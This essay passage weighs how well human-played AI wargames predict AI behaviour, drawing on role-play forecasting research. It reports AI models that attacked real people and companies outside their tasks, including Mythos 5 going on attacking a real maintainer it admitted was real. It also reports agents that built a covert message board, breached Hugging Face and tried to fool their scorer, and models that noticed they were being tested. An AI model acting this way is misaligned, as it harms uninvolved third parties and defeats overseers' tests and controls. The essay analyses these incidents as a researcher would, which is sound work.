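Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. This seems to favour the sceptics, since a model that thinks everyone is fictional may not intend to harm anyone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident.

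They started from a summary of the model's work up to just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

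After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A mistaken belief that everyone was fictional can't fully explain this, because the model could give the right answer when asked and still attack. It also often took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use those tools too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in its reasoning, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

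They call this pattern "motivated reasoning". Summerfield and colleagues would probably object to a term that implies human motives, but the experiment has much of what they wanted from this kind of research, including stepwise changes to the evidence, counted results and a comparison of several models. The result also doesn't depend on interpreting the model's reasoning, since the attacks continued whatever that reasoning meant.

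#### A part that continues offstage

Role-play could still explain much of the behaviour. Each replay began with a summary of an attack already under way, and according to Shanahan and colleagues, a model tends to continue the part it has been playing. A direct question would give it a new part, that of an honest assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's safety training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than when someone asks it a question. They could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

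Under either explanation, a potential victim is no safer if the model is only playing a role. Mythos 5 did not stop when the evidence showed that its target was real, but it usually stopped when the summary included an instruction to stop, so it seems to have responded more to directions than to facts about who would be hurt.

The replays were themselves staged, and models may have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The other six models, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour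 in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. These models had a much better excuse for thinking that nothing was real, but the incidents, like the one at the Institute, show that calling something an exercise doesn't stop a model from acting outside it. A model cast as a rogue AI in a wargame should be able to write down its moves and do nothing else.

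#### Assigned and unassigned misbehaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues advise people who test models to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This advice does not apply to a wargame whose prompt tells the model to deceive everyone. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a similar experiment, in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and then reported that it underperformed. They object that the result was consistent with the model simply following instructions.

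Organisers could get better evidence from a wargame by running the same crisis twice. The model would play an AI with a secret, misaligned goal in one version, and in the other it would have the same access but the ordinary job of assisting the company, with no instruction to be disloyal. The prompt should not mention a test of alignment, because doing so could make the model milder, as it did in Chupilkin's experiment. If the model deceived the government team only in the first version, the organisers would learn how well it follows a villain's instructions. Deception in both versions would give them a reason to worry about the model itself.

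## Can anyone credibly play a mind with alien goals and superhuman ability?

Strange goals and superior ability are separate problems for someone playing an AI, who may cope with one much better than the other. A chess computer has a goal any beginner understands, winning, and an ability no person can match. Another AI could have goals that are hard to understand but no more ability than a person. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about AI, describes an AI that searches among options people find hard to think about. Such an AI could be unpredictable even if it were less competent than a person overall.

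### Moves that would occur to nobody in the room

Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes a 1987 essay in which Schelling asked what a game can do that careful analysis can't. Games hold people's attention and let them criticise their own governments while in role, but he thought neither advantage explained why an analyst couldn't reach the same conclusions alone. He answered that nobody, however imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent can think of some of those things.

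A good reason to have someone play the AI is that they will probably have different blind spots from the government team. But there are moves nobody in the room would think of, and a superintelligence's best move may be one of them.

According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge ran into this limit when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that other science-fiction authors were having the same trouble. They had once set such beings millions of years in the future, but their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

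Yudkowsky's version of the argument uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers played much worse, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident about how a game would end than about the next move. According to Arbital, people can likewise know something about a smarter agent without being able to predict what it will do.

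Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov with a weaker grandmaster. An observer who plays far worse than both can only guess the move that looks best to them, so they make the same guess for both players. This is awkward for games in which the AI grows stronger every round. If the facilitator announces that the AI is slightly superhuman in round two and vastly superhuman in round five, the player will write the best plan they can think of both times, and the plans will be about equally clever. The facilitator has to represent the AI's growth by letting the later plans succeed more easily.

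Making the AI erratic does not help either. Arbital describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which picks its chess moves at random, using the odds an observer would give for each of Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer finds the two programs equally hard to predict. But a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that should lower its opponent's expectations, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An AI player who does bizarre things to seem alien is behaving like RandomBlue, and may teach the other teams that strange behaviour is a sign of weakness.

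Even a very intelligent agent needs a position from which it can win. Deep Blue started with as many pieces as its opponent, and it could not have won with only a king. The players in the Washington exercise assumed that the escaped AI's intelligence would make up for having only a few computers. It might, but Vinge's argument gives no way to work out how much intelligence that would take.

### When a human player's win counts

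Human players' victories are informative despite the players' limits. If a person playing the AI can take control, a more capable AI in the same position should be able to do at least as well, which would make the human player's success rate a lower bound on the AI's. Yudkowsky used this reasoning in the AI-box experiment.

The argument is damaged if the game master accepts a plan that would fail in reality, as a host who wants everyone to enjoy the evening may do. Wrongly rejecting a plan is different. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes an AI whose solution people might not recognise even if someone explained it beforehand, just as a person in the eleventh century would not understand the blueprint for an air conditioner. A game master would probably rule that such a plan failed, but this mistake would not damage the argument, because it would only make the AI look weaker than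 it is and any wins would still count.

Organisers who want a lower bound should therefore choose a strict game master who rejects any doubtful plan, and show the winning plans to specialists afterwards. Van Riper's attack on the fleet was embarrassing partly because his methods were ordinary.

If the facilitator gives the AI extra powers, a win no longer shows that the human player's plan was good enough on its own. For example, if the facilitator rules that the AI persuades a minister with an argument that nobody at the table can supply, the AI's victory depends on that ruling as well as on the player's ideas. The game can still show what the humans do next.

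The defenders also have to be competent. Players usually have half an hour per turn and no staff, and few of them have ever run a data centre, so a plan that beats them might not beat professionals. But players have one advantage over real defenders: they know the game includes an AI that may be hostile, while a real security team might spend the first month looking for a human hacker.

A more capable AI also isn't necessarily better than the player at everything. It might write better software than any programmer and still be poor at noticing that an official is about to panic. If the winning plan depended on calming that official, the player's success would be weak evidence that the AI could succeed. Specialists would have to check whether the AI could carry out each step of the plan. Even if it could, they would have learned only that the AI could take over, not whether it would try, which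 depends on its goals.

### Why a defeat is not reassuring

The argument doesn't work in reverse, so a loss by the person playing the AI doesn't show that a superhuman AI would lose. Deep Blue might easily win from a chess position where an amateur can't. The person playing the AI may have missed the best plan, run out of time or had a game master who didn't understand the plan.

Repeating the game helps less than one might expect. If the people playing the AI had a one-in-four chance of winning each game, they would still lose ten in a row about one time in 18. Twenty straight losses would make a chance that high much less plausible for human players, but would not establish any limit on what a superintelligence could do.

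Defeating the AI player is more reassuring if the defence would work against any opponent. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the right replies can't lose, however intelligent the opponent. Arbital accepts that a smarter agent may be predictable in a domain this simple and closed. A chess novice playing a powerful program can't imagine all its moves, but knows that it won't knock over the board.

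When an AI player loses, organisers should ask what stopped the AI. If the defenders guessed that it would bribe a technician, a cleverer AI might have tried something else. If it failed because the building had no network connection, being cleverer would have helped less. However, the organisers would have to be sure that there was no connection, and a real developer could be wrong about that.

### Forecasting people by playing them

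Players also have to portray goals they don't share. The best evidence that people can do this comes from forecasting research by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who tested whether role-play predicts what parties to a conflict will decide.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compares forecasts of the decisions made in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' dispute, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Green disguised the names and discarded forecasts from people who recognised a conflict. Some students and 23 game theorists read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list. Other students took the parts of the people involved and acted out the conflict, and Green counted the decision they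 reached as their forecast.

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) then tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Using nine conflicts, they asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation, without acting it out.

| Method | Correct in eight conflicts (Green) | Correct in nine conflicts (Green and Armstrong) |
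|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% | 28% |
| Unaided judgement, students | 31% | |
| Unaided judgement, game theorists | 31% | |
| Thinking about the roles, students | | 33% |
| Thinking about the roles, naval postgraduates | | 31% |
| Acting out the roles, students | 62% | 60% |

Only interaction made much difference. Experts who thought hard about the other side did about as well as chance, while students who acted out the conflict were right about twice as often. Experience didn't help the game theorists either. Those with less than five years of it were right 38 per cent of the time, and the rest 29 per cent. Green also asked 77 people, including academics, students and professional mediators, how accurate they expected each group to be. Their median estimates favoured the game theorists, at 50 per cent, over the role-players, at 40 per cent.

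*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) suggested that interaction matters because few people can work through a negotiation in their heads. A forecaster has to predict how one side will react to an offer, how the other will react to that, and so on until they settle, with each step adding uncertainty. Role-players produce this chain of reactions by responding to each other.

Role-play's accuracy in Green's eight conflicts ranged from 90 per cent for the Euphrates dispute to 29 per cent for a protest by Dutch artists, although it beat the other methods in every case. Armstrong warned that researchers may pick conflicts with surprising outcomes, which would make experts look worse than they are. Green checked for this by comparing the conflicts that game theorists found easy with those they found hard. Role-play reduced the error by about the same amount in both groups.

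### Whether the result extends to a machine

The students who played Iraqi and Syrian leaders had presumably never commanded an army, yet nine in ten of their forecasts were right. Armstrong recommends choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, but the little evidence he found suggested that casting hardly matters. One review had concluded that experts and novices produced similar results in political role-plays. By the same reasoning, perhaps anyone can play an AI.

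But the student and the general are both human, so the student already knows what it is like to be threatened, to fear humiliation and to want to end a quarrel without seeming to give in. The AI character might have none of these feelings. Every role in these studies was a human one, so the finding that casting hardly matters is evidence only about people playing other people.

Armstrong also left open whether players should act as they would in the situation or as they believe the real decision-maker would. Earlier research had found that this choice could change the outcome substantially. Both instructions are risky for someone playing an AI, because the first is mirror-imaging and the second requires a theory of the AI that nobody at the table can check. Armstrong advised running some sessions each way and trusting the results less if they differed. Organisers of AI exercises could easily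 do the same.

AI games also differ from the successful role-plays in the number of parties and the choices open to players. Armstrong expected role-play to work best when two parties are in conflict. With many parties, it may have no advantage. Washington and Lee University holds mock conventions to predict whom an American party will nominate for president, and over one period they were right about eight of 12 nominations, the same as opinion polls. The Endgame had even more kinds of actor to represent. Green's role-players chose from a short list of decisions, whereas an AI player can usually write anything.

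The findings probably extend to the human roles in an AI exercise. After an AI shuts down a port, for example, role-players may predict the argument between a president and a company chief better than an expert working alone. This is encouraging for exercises such as Robot Insurgency, where everyone plays a human. But the role-players in these studies were wrong about two times in five, and nobody played China to react to RAND's participants.

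### Who chooses the goals?

A player who could portray any goal perfectly would still need to know which goal to portray. If the designers choose it by a goal draw, their list has a large effect on how often the AI takes over. The overall chance of a takeover is the sum, over all the goals on the list, of the chance of drawing each goal multiplied by the chance of a takeover given that goal:

P(takeover) = Σ P(goal) × P(takeover | goal)

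The following numbers are invented. Suppose designers choose the AI's goal by rolling a ten-sided die, with each face assigned to one of three goals. They know from hundreds of games how often the AI takes over with each goal. Three groups of designers use the same rules and equally good players, but each group divides the faces among the goals differently.

| AI's goal | Takeovers with this goal | Faces, list A | Faces, list B | Faces, list C |
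|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what people want | 2% | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Survive, whatever the cost to people | 30% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Acquire as much computing power as possible | 80% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Takeovers overall** | | **26%** | **13%** | **49%** |

For list A, the sum is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.26. List B gives 0.126 and list C gives 0.494. The third group would report nearly four times as many takeovers as the second, although no player did anything differently. A newspaper report that "AI takes over in half of wargames" would mostly reflect how the third group had numbered its die.

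Designers can avoid this by publishing the results for each goal separately. A reader who thinks list C is far too pessimistic can then substitute their own odds. The players' contribution is also in these separate results, though they still depend on the rulings and on how well a person can play each goal.

Publishing the odds does not help with a goal that the designers never thought of. No roll of the die can select that goal, so it adds nothing to the total, however likely or dangerous it is in reality. This is Schelling's problem again, and the opponent can't solve it here because the AI player gets the goal from the designers.

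### An incident to compare with the games

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

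OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they could all reach the same internal store of software packages. An agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents would see the folders' names, so it used a folder name to ask for help.

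About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from using it because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

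OpenAI had no scorer checking the transcripts in the way the agents feared, and the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they had calculated.

#### What players had imagined

Some exercises had already included a similar motive. The AI in The Treacherous Turn's introductory scenario pursues a high score, and one group in an AI Futures exercise drew an AI prone to reward hacking. But Adler's AI put its own survival first, and other players' AIs worried about their successors or the character of their company's leaders. If an AI player had announced an attack on an uninvolved company to learn how an exam was marked, the game master might have been puzzled and asked for an explanation.

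The agents also treated their own survival differently than Adler's character did. Some ran experiments that could crash their own programs or ruin their chance of passing, in order to learn more about the scorer. Other agents recruited them for this, sometimes with considerable pressure, and one asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". Many volunteers had less to lose than this suggests, because they had little time left or thought the scorer would fail them anyway. But a player who assumed that every AI tries to preserve itself would still have misjudged these agents.

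Games with a single AI player usually assume that copies of a model understand each other. The July agents started out isolated and built an organisation. They gave themselves names, set up mailboxes, assigned work and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering. Their coordination often went badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. After another accidentally impersonated a colleague, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

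The agents' scruples were just as hard to predict. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but usually continued. Yet when one agent proposed sending a researcher a polite email to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first obeyed. A person playing a rogue AI would be unlikely to invent a character that breaks into a company's servers but thinks it wrong to send that email. If someone did, the other players might call the character inconsistent.

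None of this required superhuman insight. The agents were skilled hackers and worked at a speed and scale that no team of players could match, but they were also strange and sometimes foolish, and they spent days trying to outwit an examiner who wasn't there. An AI player who concentrates on being brilliant will miss this kind of danger, which a player no cleverer than the agents could portray. Game masters could help by letting the AI act on false beliefs.

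#### How far to trust the comparison

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They didn't have time to check the counts of motives carefully, and they couldn't question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents under investigation.

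The agents may also have helped each other because of their training. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, their talk of sacrifice reflects obedience more than concern for their peers.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the players, who were mostly imagining more capable AIs in later years. Few of their games have a published record, and somebody may have thought of a message board in an unpublished one. In a fairer test, based on Green's method, organisers could disguise the incident, ask one group to play isolated agents with impossible tasks, and ask another to predict the agents' behaviour without role-playing. Both groups would choose from the same list of outcomes, and the organisers would discard answers from anyone who recognised the case.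 If the role-players did much better, this would be the first direct sign that Green and Armstrong's result extends to machines. One incident would not be enough, but OpenAI and other developers have disclosed more.

### Are AI wargames too speculative?

Some people doubt that these games are worth running. A military wargame uses weapons with known ranges and armies that have fought before, whereas the designers of an AI game have to guess what the AI can do, what it wants and how quickly it will improve. They could run many games with different assumptions, but a sceptic in one online discussion thought it would be incredibly hard to design games that produced anything useful. The invented dice are a severe example of this guesswork.

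The person who had proposed the game in that discussion mostly agreed, but argued that military games teach players about an established model of war, while AI games produce concrete situations that people can compare with whatever models of AI they have. Written arguments about AI tend to discuss one thing at a time for clarity, whereas players in a game may have to deal with a company's lead, a treaty and a suspicious test result together in the same turn. The proposer thought such a game would make deeper conversations faster and clearer, but did not claim it had predictive power.

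This is a good reason to play, but not to quote the results as forecasts. The benefit is also hard to check, because nearly everyone leaves an absorbing game feeling that they have learned something. Schelling's remark suggests a simple test. Before the game, all the participants would privately list every move they could imagine the AI making. Afterwards, the organisers would count the moves played that were on nobody's list and ask specialists which of them could work. If several games produced no such moves, the participants could have compared lists instead of playing.
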